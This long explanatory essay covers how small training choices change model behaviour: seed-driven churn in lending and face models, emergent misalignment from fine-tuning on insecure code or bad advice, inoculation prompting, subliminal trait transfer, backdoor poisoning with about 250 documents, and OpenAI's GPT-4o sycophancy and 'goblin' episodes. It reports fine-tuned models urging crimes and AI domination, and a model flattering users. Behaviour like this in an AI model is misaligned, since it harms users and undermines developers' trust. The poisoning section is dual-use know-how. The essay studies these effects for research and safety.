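Churn is the share of individual predictions that change when a developer replaces one version of a model with another. Discrepancy is the highest churn possible within the set of competing models. D'Amour and colleagues also measured churn between retrained models. Two ResNet-50 models that differed only in their seed gave different predictions for 16% of ordinary photos, despite practically equal accuracy, and for 51% of photos showing familiar objects in unusual settings. For BiT, the figures were 6% and 25%.

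Churn matters even when an update improves accuracy. Suppose the lender's new model makes 90 errors instead of 100, and its churn is 10%. The new model has corrected 55 old mistakes and made 45 new ones, since 100 − 55 + 45 = 90. An accuracy test alone would show the one-point gain, but not the 45 people whom the old model judged correctly and the new one gets wrong.

### Removing one person's record

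The choice of seed is openly random. In *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, Black and Fredrikson (2021) instead held the seed fixed, switched off the small random variations of graphics chips, and changed the training data by a single record in five public datasets. For most of the datasets, they drew 100 records at random, removed them one at a time, retrained the network from the same starting weights each time, and noted whose predictions changed.

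One task was to predict from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. With a 39-year-old man in the training data, the model predicted with 0.87 confidence that a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a bachelor's degree earned more than that. Without him, it predicted that she did not. He had left school after the 11th grade and worked in the service industry, so he had no obvious connection to her. Removing him changed 603 predictions in all, about 2% of the dataset.

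Every record they removed changed the prediction for at least one other person. In at least one retraining, the prediction changed for about 7% of people in a German credit dataset and about 10% in the census data. Across all five datasets, the share ranged from roughly 4% to 77%. The highest figure came from a model that judges whether two photographs show the same face, but some of those changes may have occurred because its training still picked pairs of faces at random.

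On most of the datasets, many of the predictions that changed when one person's record was removed had confidence above 0.9, so the changes were not limited to borderline cases. Larger datasets and more accurate models didn't reliably reduce these changes. In a small illustration with two inputs, removing a point barely moved the model's decision boundary nearby but shifted it in distant regions. This may be why the people affected often look unrelated to the person removed. The study used research models and does not show how often a real lender's decisions depend on one record.

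Averages like these do not show how secure a particular person's result is. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) proposes a measure called self-consistency, which is based on the variance between models' predictions and amounts to the chance that two retrained models agree about someone. If 60 of 100 models would approve an applicant and 40 would refuse, 2,400 of the 4,950 possible pairs disagree, so self-consistency is about 52%, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. If all the models agree, it is 100%. In the dissertation *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, which has a chapter on this work, Cooper (2024) argues that some decisions vary so much between models that they are effectively arbitrary.

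### When a better score is luck

If retraining one method changes its score, a small lead over another method may be luck. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) examines this problem in medical imaging. An earlier study had estimated that 86% of papers on image classification claimed one method was better despite a more than 5% risk that the true order was the reverse. That estimate allowed for the limited number of test images but not for the random seed used in training.

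Sanchez and colleagues added the seed as a second source of error. If *s* is the uncertainty from the test images and δ is the standard deviation between seeds, the uncertainty in the difference between two methods becomes √(*s*² + 2δ²). They set δ at one percentage point, in the middle of what earlier studies found. Even with unlimited test images, where *s* is zero, about 1.4 points of uncertainty remain. A one-point lead then has roughly a 24% chance of being in the wrong direction, and a lead must reach about 2.3 points to bring that below 5%. With realistic numbers of images, the necessary lead in their simulations was above three points.

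The calculation applies to claims that one method is better than another, the usual kind of claim in papers. A hospital choosing between two finished models doesn't need to allow for seeds it will never use. The researchers also warn that they estimated δ from datasets of a few hundred images, and that seeds may matter less on larger ones. The study did not include language models.

### Is a decision that turns on a seed arbitrary?

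Black and Fredrikson argue that a decision can be unfair even if no group does worse than another, because it has no consistent and intelligible basis. If a lender refuses someone whom an equally accurate model would have approved, the refusal depended on the random seed or on someone else's record in the training data, and neither is a reason to refuse a loan. They apply the same argument to arrests. US police need probable cause, and a face match that would disappear if an unrelated person were removed from the training data is a weak basis for it.

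A defender of the lender can answer that any rule needs a cutoff. A human lender who requires a credit score of 620 turns away an applicant with 619, though a cutoff of 615 would have been just as sensible. A trained model's weights are also fixed, so two applicants with identical records get the same score, barring differences in how the model is served. On this view, the seed helped choose the rule, and the lender applied it equally to everyone.

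This seems right for applicants who are close to the line under any reasonable rule. It is less convincing for the people in Black and Fredrikson's experiments whose predictions flipped from one high-confidence answer to the opposite. The confidence scores may have been wrong and these people may have been borderline, but the lender could not have known this from the model. An applicant who misses a published cut-off by one point also knows what to improve, whereas someone refused because of a random seed may get an explanation, such as a short credit history, that fits this model but not an equally accurate one. Marx and colleagues warned about contradictory explanations of this kind.

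Averaging several models removes much of the random variation between training runs. In the studies that Sanchez and colleagues collected, scores for finding cancer in lymph nodes on two-dimensional scans had a standard deviation between seeds of 2.4 points for single models and 0.5 for combined models. Combining models can also make individual decisions more consistent. If 60% of retrained models would approve an applicant, the chance of approval is 60% with one model but about 98% with a majority vote of 101. If 51% would approve, the vote raises the chance only to about 58%. Cooper's method combines the models but makes no prediction when they disagree too much, so somebody has to decide those cases another way.

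Taking a majority vote among retrained models makes a decision more repeatable, but not necessarily better. If most of the models rely on a stereotype, the majority decision will reflect it. D'Amour and colleagues similarly note that averaging is not guaranteed to do better on stress tests than a carefully chosen single model.

Multiplicity can also help the people affected, because it gives developers a choice. Since BERT's reliance on gender was almost unrelated to its accuracy, a developer could have chosen a model that relied less on gender and lost little or no accuracy. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023) found that changing the order of the training data in a single pass could control accuracy for particular groups, with a negligible effect on overall performance. A developer who knows this can't easily claim that accuracy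 required an unfair model.

These gains in fairness may not last. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute cites work on clinical text in which the improvement from reducing bias was not statistically significant across random seeds. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) warn that firms could deliberately pick a model that looks fair on one training set but isn't fair in use. Testing the chosen model on new data guards against both problems, but it doesn't narrow the choice to one model. When Marx and colleagues selected among competing COMPAS models for equal accuracy between African Americans and others, 102 models were still practically tied. A footnote in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* makes the general objection that the arbitrariness moves to the choice of model.

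Arbitrariness is a weak objection to all learned models, since some remains under any rule, but a much stronger one against a developer who could have retrained the model a few times to find the people whose results changed, and didn't. Marx and colleagues recommend reporting ambiguity and discrepancy alongside test error, and suggest that a developer might give people with conflicting predictions the favourable one. In the COMPAS data that would apply to up to 44% of people, and a court might reasonably see this as a reason not to use the model at all.

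## How much can a few training examples change a language model?

Fine-tuning a language model for one kind of task can unintentionally change its behaviour on others. In 2025, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The new model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. One answer said that AI should enslave humanity. These rates come from Nature Asia's Japanese press summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*.

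"Misaligned" here means harmful, malicious or unethical in a way the developer did not want. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia, they also found it in other models, including one from the Chinese company Alibaba.

### Identical answers, different requests

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes two controls in the original experiment. In one, the answers contained secure code, and the fine-tuned model did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause the effect.

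The other control kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching or testing a security scanner. Fine-tuning on these examples did not cause broad misalignment either, so the flawed code alone can't be the cause. What the model learns from an answer also depends on the request. The same code harms someone who wants working software and isn't told about the flaw, but helps a teacher who asked for a flawed example.

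An engineer who checked only the answers would find no difference between the harmful dataset and the harmless one. But the control does not prove that the model understands anyone's intentions. Writing insecure code when a user asks for it is ordinary instruction-following, so training may have less to change.

Giordani looked for this difference in the training process. He compared the examples' gradients, the directions in which each example would push the model's weights. Examples from the same dataset tended to push in similar directions, while examples from different datasets pushed in unrelated or opposite ones. The opposition may be partly an artefact, because he first subtracted an average from the gradients. If that average covered both datasets, subtracting it would make the two groups look opposed even if they were only different.

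### How far the result holds

Researchers at OpenAI repeated the experiment with bad advice (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions for each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers with three random seeds. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and a reviewer is more likely to miss them.

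The "few" examples in these experiments numbered in the thousands, which is small only in comparison with pretraining. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in a set of 6,000, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health answers were subtly wrong. With code, three quarters of the answers had to be bad before it appeared.

Examples that are not harmful in themselves can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. This caused some emergent misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not.

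Most fine-tuning does not cause broad misalignment. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets chosen because they can cause it. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no broad misalignment. Their tests left out questions on the subject of the training data, because a model trained on bad medical advice can give more of it without being broadly misaligned.

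The rates are less reliable than the contrast with the controls. Domingues and colleagues point out that many studies use from fewer than ten to about fifty questions and have another language model judge the answers. A different judge or cut-off can change the rate considerably. Two models with the same overall rate can also misbehave in different ways. Wang and colleagues found, for instance, that models trained on insecure code talked more about control, while those trained on bad advice gave more harmful recommendations. The newer benchmark therefore measures eight behaviours separately, with 3,202 test items. But it used only one random seed for each combination of model and dataset, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

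The format of training examples also affects how much misalignment they cause. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote advice as computer code that returned the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as advice about programming. Presenting the same content as code rather than advice cut the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average.

It may be easy to reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw a smaller model recover even faster, after just 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery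 disappeared. They tested a different model and different data, so this doesn't refute the OpenAI result, but it is a good reason to check answer lengths before trusting a quick repair.

### Why would a narrow lesson spread?

One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a persona, a general pattern of behaviour that the model learned in pretraining by imitating many characters, including villains. Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can sometimes interpret. The feature with the strongest influence on misalignment was most active on the speech of morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original model's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity made them behave better. On this account, a villain would give bad car advice, so strengthening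 the villain persona helps the model match the training examples but also changes its answers to other questions.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

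Another explanation is that the broad change is easier to learn than the narrow one. The forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* summarises a study in which a generally misaligned model consistently fitted the narrow training data better than one misaligned only on the training subject.

A toy calculation shows how that can happen. Let a model's tendency to give bad answers be *cu* + *v* on coding questions and *cu* on all others. The weight *u* acts everywhere, *v* acts only on code, and *c* is the strength of the general pattern that *u* controls. Both weights start at zero, and training on bad code reduces the error (1 − *cu* − *v*)². Each training step moves a weight in proportion to its influence on the output, so *u* grows *c* times as fast as *v*. When the error reaches zero, *cu* + *v* = 1, and the tendency on questions unrelated to code is

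*cu* = *c*² / (1 + *c*²)

If *c* is 1, half of the new tendency spreads beyond coding. If *c* is 3, 90% does. The training examples are all about code, so nothing in them discourages this spread. Adding good answers on other subjects would push *cu* back towards zero and leave *v* to produce the new tendency. The calculation also suggests that the two explanations are compatible, since a villain already learned in pretraining would be a reason for *c* to be large.

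Giordani proposed instead that insecure code wears away earlier alignment training, so that the tendencies of the pretrained model return. In his tests, the misaligned model and the pretrained model assigned similar probabilities to a harmful answer that the aligned model was unlikely to give. But Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It scored 7% for misalignment beforehand, all in a few narrow areas, and afterwards became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version did. Loss of safety training can't explain that change, although fine-tuning may have worn away other parts of the model's earlier training.

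Li and colleagues dispute the persona account. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured how far its representation inside the original model lay from the average of the training prompts. Closer prompts got more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. When they instead prompted a model to act like an evil character, distance made no difference. This is good evidence against a complete switch of character, but it doesn't rule out a persona that is stronger near the training data and weaker further away. The correlation overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the result from each model's best layer.

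Another result from the same study is harder to explain by one general persona. In one model, the researchers found the direction of internal activity associated with misalignment from insecure code. Removing that direction from a version of the same model trained on bad medical advice increased misalignment. Different datasets may therefore strengthen different patterns that produce similar answers.

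### An instruction that limits the spread

If the request changes what a model learns from an answer, developers can use requests to limit the learning of unwanted behaviour. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when the model is in use. Tan and colleagues first tried this on a harmless case, training GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, which normally taught it both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the model later answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals. The instruction somewhat weakened GPT-4.1's tendency to learn capitals, but did not do so in a smaller model.

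They then placed "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the examples in three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. This almost completely prevented broad misalignment, while the models still learned the narrow task. An instruction that described the hidden errors in the code also worked, but a similarly worded one that did not mention them failed.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. In the toy calculation, suppose the instruction alone raises the tendency to 0.9. Training then needs to add only the remaining 0.1, and with *c* at 3 the amount that spreads falls from 0.9 to 0.09. The same reasoning explains the control with legitimate requests for insecure code, which Tan and colleagues regard as a form of inoculation. The toy calculation is incomplete, since it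 also implies that the model would barely learn the narrow task. The real models did learn it, possibly because the instruction described general malice rather than insecure code.

A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), tested the method on style. The training answers were both playful and brief. When the training prompts included an instruction to be brief, the model learned almost all of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. A developer can therefore use an added instruction to choose which of two habits a model learns, without rewriting any of the answers.

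Inoculation does not protect a model completely. A system prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in the inoculated models, even though the prompt mentions only code. Tan and colleagues could not explain this misalignment, and a test without such a prompt would miss it. The wording of the inoculation instructions also matters. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that the instructions often failed to produce the unwanted behaviour in the original model, perhaps because it refused. The researchers tried ten rephrasings and got better results with one that asked for a "villainous and wicked advisor".

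### Ordinary fine-tuning and refusals

Emergent misalignment mainly concerns harmful answers to harmless questions. Researchers already knew that fine-tuning can also make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that even common, benign datasets could weaken a model's safety training, though less than harmful ones did. The study dates from the time of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so its exact rates are a poor guide to current models. It warned companies that customise a model for their own use not to assume that it stays as safe as the original.

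The OpenAI study found a related problem in newer models. GPT-4o gave some slightly incoherent and misaligned answers after only 5 to 10 training steps on harmless text written by people. Wang and colleagues saw this only when fine-tuning had made the model slightly incoherent or when it was slightly misaligned to begin with. The experiment measured bad answers in general, so it supports the broader warning from 2023 but does not show that refusals weakened.

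A model's refusals need to be tested separately from its other answers. Rao and colleagues also ran their misaligned models on a standard set of harmful requests and saw no strong change, though the same models gave harmful answers to innocent questions. A company that checked only whether its model still refused dangerous requests would have missed the problem.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

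Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that training examples can pass on a trait even when a careful reader would see nothing odd in them, unlike the examples in the experiments so far. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered the results to remove any reference to the trait, then fine-tuned another copy of the model, the student, on the numbers. The student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. The researchers called this subliminal learning. According to the Nature Asia summary, the traits tested were simple, such as favourite animals and trees, so more complex traits need further study.

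The effect depends largely on the teacher and student having the same starting weights. A model with two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, shows why. Both start at zero. *w*₁ sets the model's preference for owls, and the numbers it outputs depend on *w*₁ + *w*₂, because weights in a neural network serve many purposes. The teacher's *w*₁ rises to 1, which raises its number output to 1. Training a student to match that output moves both weights equally until they sum to 1, so each ends at 1/2. The student has acquired half of the teacher's preference for owls from numbers alone. If the student were a different model, whose numbers depend on *w*₂ − *w*₁, it would match the teacher's output with *w*₁ = −1/2 and *w*₂ = 1/2, and its preference for owls would fall.

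The general argument has the same form. Let Δ be the teacher's small change from the shared starting weights, and let *J* be the matrix of how strongly each weight affects the outputs that the student copies. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. With a squared error, the student's first training step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ, and its overlap with the teacher's change is

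Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student's first step never moves it away from the teacher, whatever the data are about. If the student starts from other weights, it has a different matrix, *K*, and the overlap becomes Δᵀ*K*ᵀ*J*Δ, which can be positive or negative.

This proof covers only the first step near the shared starting point, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, and real training takes many steps. Kitkana and Arora tested whether the result still holds over many steps in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). They built a small network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned the digits. The student learned to copy only the teacher's three meaningless outputs, on images of random noise, and afterwards recognised 55% of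 real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Its accuracy ranged from 26% to 76% across 100 seeds.

The directions that improved copying and digit recognition were almost unrelated, but they agreed slightly on 78% of the training steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared part of each step, digit accuracy fell to 10% while copying was as good as before, so the digit skill had transferred through a very weak bias repeated over many steps.

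Language models show the effect less reliably. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. The effect was weak or absent when the add-on was the wrong size, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, and they did not find it at all in Llama 3.1. The table shows how often students with one size of add-on named the wolf, the animal their teacher had been told to love.

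| System prompt in training | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with the ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

All the students were copies of the same Qwen model, and the prompts do not mention wolves. Yet the effect of the training data depends on a system prompt that looks like a formality. A developer who tested the second student with the Qwen prompt would conclude that it almost never names wolves, but a one-line change to the prompt would reveal a strong preference for them.

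Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, agree that the effect in language models needs LoRA. They found that the instruction given to the teacher shifts its internal activity mainly in one direction, which the student learns to reproduce. When they removed that direction while the teacher was writing its numbers, students no longer picked up the trait. Calling the general principle an "artifact" goes too far, because Kitkana and Arora's small network had no LoRA add-on, but the word is a fair warning against assuming that every model trained on another's output inherits its habits. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal, while filtering by meaning leaves it intact. A developer therefore needs a record of which model wrote the data to assess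 the risk.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Poisoning means deliberately inserting harmful training data. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, using three random seeds for each set-up. The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish only when the input contained a particular phrase. A behaviour triggered in this way is called a backdoor.

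The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. When the researchers poisoned fine-tuning data instead, the number of bad examples again mattered more than their percentage. The share of data affected is therefore a poor measure of how small a change is. So is the computing power the change takes, which some laws use to decide whether a modification counts.

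This seems to conflict with the OpenAI experiments, where bad answers had to make up at least a quarter of the data, but the two kinds of training teach different things. The poisoned documents link one unusual phrase to one behaviour, and clean text does little to contradict that link because it rarely contains the phrase, whereas good health answers directly contradict bad ones. Wang and colleagues also caution that their figures are not a minimum. In the same experiments, the toxic-persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although their tests found no misaligned answers at that level.

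Accidental errors in a dataset are unlikely to be as consistent as a planned attack, so 250 documents with such errors would not usually have this effect. The largest model in the study is also much smaller than today's leading ones, and gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. A related experiment used a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The rate varied with how the poisoned examples had been spread through the training data, even though the backdoor had worked almost perfectly in every case before the clean training.

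## What happened when developers adjusted rewards and style?

Developers can also change a model's general behaviour by accident, without any bad training examples, when they adjust what reinforcement learning rewards. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter people, which researchers call sycophancy. It also confirmed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine (Infobae, 2026). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

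### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. To make such an update, staff often test many minor adjustments separately, then combine them in a single model and evaluate it. The reward signals in reinforcement learning include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The mix of signals and the weight given to each shape how the finished model behaves.

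The April update combined several changes, including some to the use of feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The combined model's results on OpenAI's fixed sets of test prompts were generally good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with other users'. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, a risk staff had been discussing for some time. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well. It later said that this was the wrong decision.

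The A/B test was also not fully independent of the new reward. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the reward was based on the same kind of feedback. If the reward taught the model to please people at the expense of good advice, that change could itself raise the model's ratings.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched the early reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday the model was clearly not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle, and it later listed "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch" among the lessons it had learned.

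### How an extra reward can reverse a preference

A small calculation shows how adding a new reward can weaken an old one whose weight stays the same. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. The main reward, for honest and accurate advice, has a weight of 0.7, and a reward for clear writing has a weight of 0.3. The developer then adds a reward for predicted thumbs-up ratings, with a weight of 0.4. These weights are illustrative because OpenAI did not publish its own.

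| Answer | Honesty (weight 0.7) | Clarity (weight 0.3) | Old total | Thumbs-up (weight 0.4) | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.3 | 0.86 |
| Praises the plan | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.9 | 0.92 |

Under the old rewards, training makes the honest answer more likely. With the new reward added, training favours the flattering answer, even though honesty keeps its weight of 0.7 and each answer is as honest as before. Honesty's share of the total weight falls from 70% to 50%. The honest answer led by 0.18 under the old rewards, and the flattering answer scores 0.6 higher on the new one, so the order reverses once the new reward's weight exceeds 0.18 ÷ 0.6 = 0.3.

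The same arithmetic shows why testing each change separately isn't enough. If the thumbs-up reward had a weight of only 0.2, it would cut the honest answer's lead by 0.12, to 0.06. Suppose another team changes the training in a way that also cuts the lead by 0.12. Training still favours the honest answer with either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.06. Simply adding the two effects is enough to reverse the order, without any more complicated interaction between the changes.

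OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user feedback probably amplified the effect. But it presents this as an early assessment, in which each change "may have played a part". It published no figures for how much more the model flattered people, and no ablation, in which it would have removed the changes one at a time and retrained the model. It had seen the memory feature make flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had given a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

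There is good reason to blame the update as a whole, since the behaviour appeared with it and OpenAI got more balanced answers by restoring the earlier version. The thumbs-up reward in particular is a plausible cause, but the evidence is indirect. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* summarises a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, in which 11 AI models took the user's side in personal dilemmas 49% more often than people did. The study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and came away more convinced that they were right. A reward based on users' approval could therefore easily encourage flattery, but the study can't show how much it did so in GPT-4o.

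### Goblins outside the Nerdy personality

After the flattery episode, OpenAI promised to let users choose from several default personalities. It later offered one called Nerdy. In the system prompt, OpenAI asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor who "must undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger problem that resulted from training for this personality.

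In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in the model's metaphors asked the team to include them. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem especially alarming, and OpenAI resumed the investigation only months later, when GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise.

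This time OpenAI found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response elsewhere. OpenAI argued that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. The playful system prompt explained part of the difference, but not why the habit kept growing from one model to the next.

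OpenAI went back to answers that models had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, it compared the scores of answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of answers that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. If the words had made no difference, the figure should have been near 50%. The company did not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with the creature answers scoring higher in 16. If the datasets are independent, a result of 16 or more out of 21 would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time.

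The comparison doesn't prove that the reward responded to the word "goblin" itself. Answers with goblins in them were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same answer and scoring it again would show whether the word itself affected the score. Either way, training will make goblins more common if playful answers score well and goblins appear mostly in playful answers.

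### Why the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. Yet it found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt.

A language model's way of choosing words offers one possible explanation. The model computes a score for every possible next word, and for a rare word the probability is roughly proportional to

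*e*^(*a* + *u*)

where *a* is the part of the score that depends on the context and *u* is a part common to all contexts. If rewarding Nerdy answers raises *u* by 0.7, the probability about doubles everywhere, because *e*^0.7 is about 2. Suppose "goblin" appeared 80 times in every 100,000 Nerdy responses and once in every 100,000 others. The numbers become 160 and 2. The proportional rise is identical, but the increase outside Nerdy is so small in absolute terms that few people would notice it.

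This is the same kind of spread as in the toy calculation for bad code. OpenAI concluded that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. Something else common to both settings, such as another reward or new data, could also have raised both rates. A direct test would be to train the same model without the Nerdy reward and see whether mentions of goblins still increased, but OpenAI reported no such run.

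The company also described a feedback loop in which the model learns from its own writing. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the high-scoring answers mention goblins. The model then mentions them more often. Developers reuse some of its answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes it even more likely to mention goblins.

Whether such a loop dies down or runs away depends on two quantities. Let *m* be the share of fine-tuning examples that come from the previous model, and let *s* be how many times likelier developers are to keep an answer if it contains the word. If a share *h* of the human-written examples contain the word and a share *p* of the previous model's answers do, the share in the next model, *p*′, is approximately

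*p*′ = (1 − *m*)*h* + *msp*

This assumes that the word is rare and that a model uses it as often as its fine-tuning examples do. Take *m* = 1/2, and suppose the word first appears in 1 of every 10,000 examples and answers. With *s* = 1.5, usage rises towards 2 in 10,000 and levels off. With *s* = 3, it rises from 1 to 2, 3.5, 5.75 and 9.1 in 10,000 over four generations, and keeps growing. The dividing line is *ms* = 1, where each goblin in one model's answers leads to one in the next model's.

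The equation also suggests that removing the reward would not be enough. If developers stop favouring the word after four generations, so that *s* falls to 1, usage drops to 5.1 in 10,000 in the next model and 3.0 in the one after, because the word persists for a while in the old answers used for training. Filtering it out of those answers works immediately.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. These fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone found the cause of the goblin mentions. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

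When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples, it found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal habits, but most mentions of frogs were relevant to the conversation. The search confirmed that creature words had entered the data, as the loop requires. It did not measure how much of the increase came from reused answers and how much came directly from the reward, so the loop plausibly contributed, but by an unknown amount.

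OpenAI had to suppress the habit in Codex, its programming tool, with an instruction rather than a change to the model itself. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The model still had the tendency, and OpenAI published a command to remove the instruction for users who wanted the goblins back.

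An out-of-place mention of a goblin does little harm, which is partly why OpenAI could be so open about the problem. The habit is also unusually easy to trace, because anyone can count a distinctive word. A tendency to sound overconfident could spread through the same steps, but a word search would not find it.

### Shorter answers in GPT-6 Luna

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's style again. In the release notes, it promised more concise answers and less excessively flattering language, according to Tom's Guide. The update applied to GPT-6 Luna, which serves people on the free plan, people on the low-cost Go plan and people who aren't logged in. Plus and Pro subscribers get it only as a fallback, once they reach a message limit. Two weeks earlier, Arizona's attorney general had sued OpenAI, alleging that it concealed features that make ChatGPT sycophantic in order to keep people,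 including minors, on the service.

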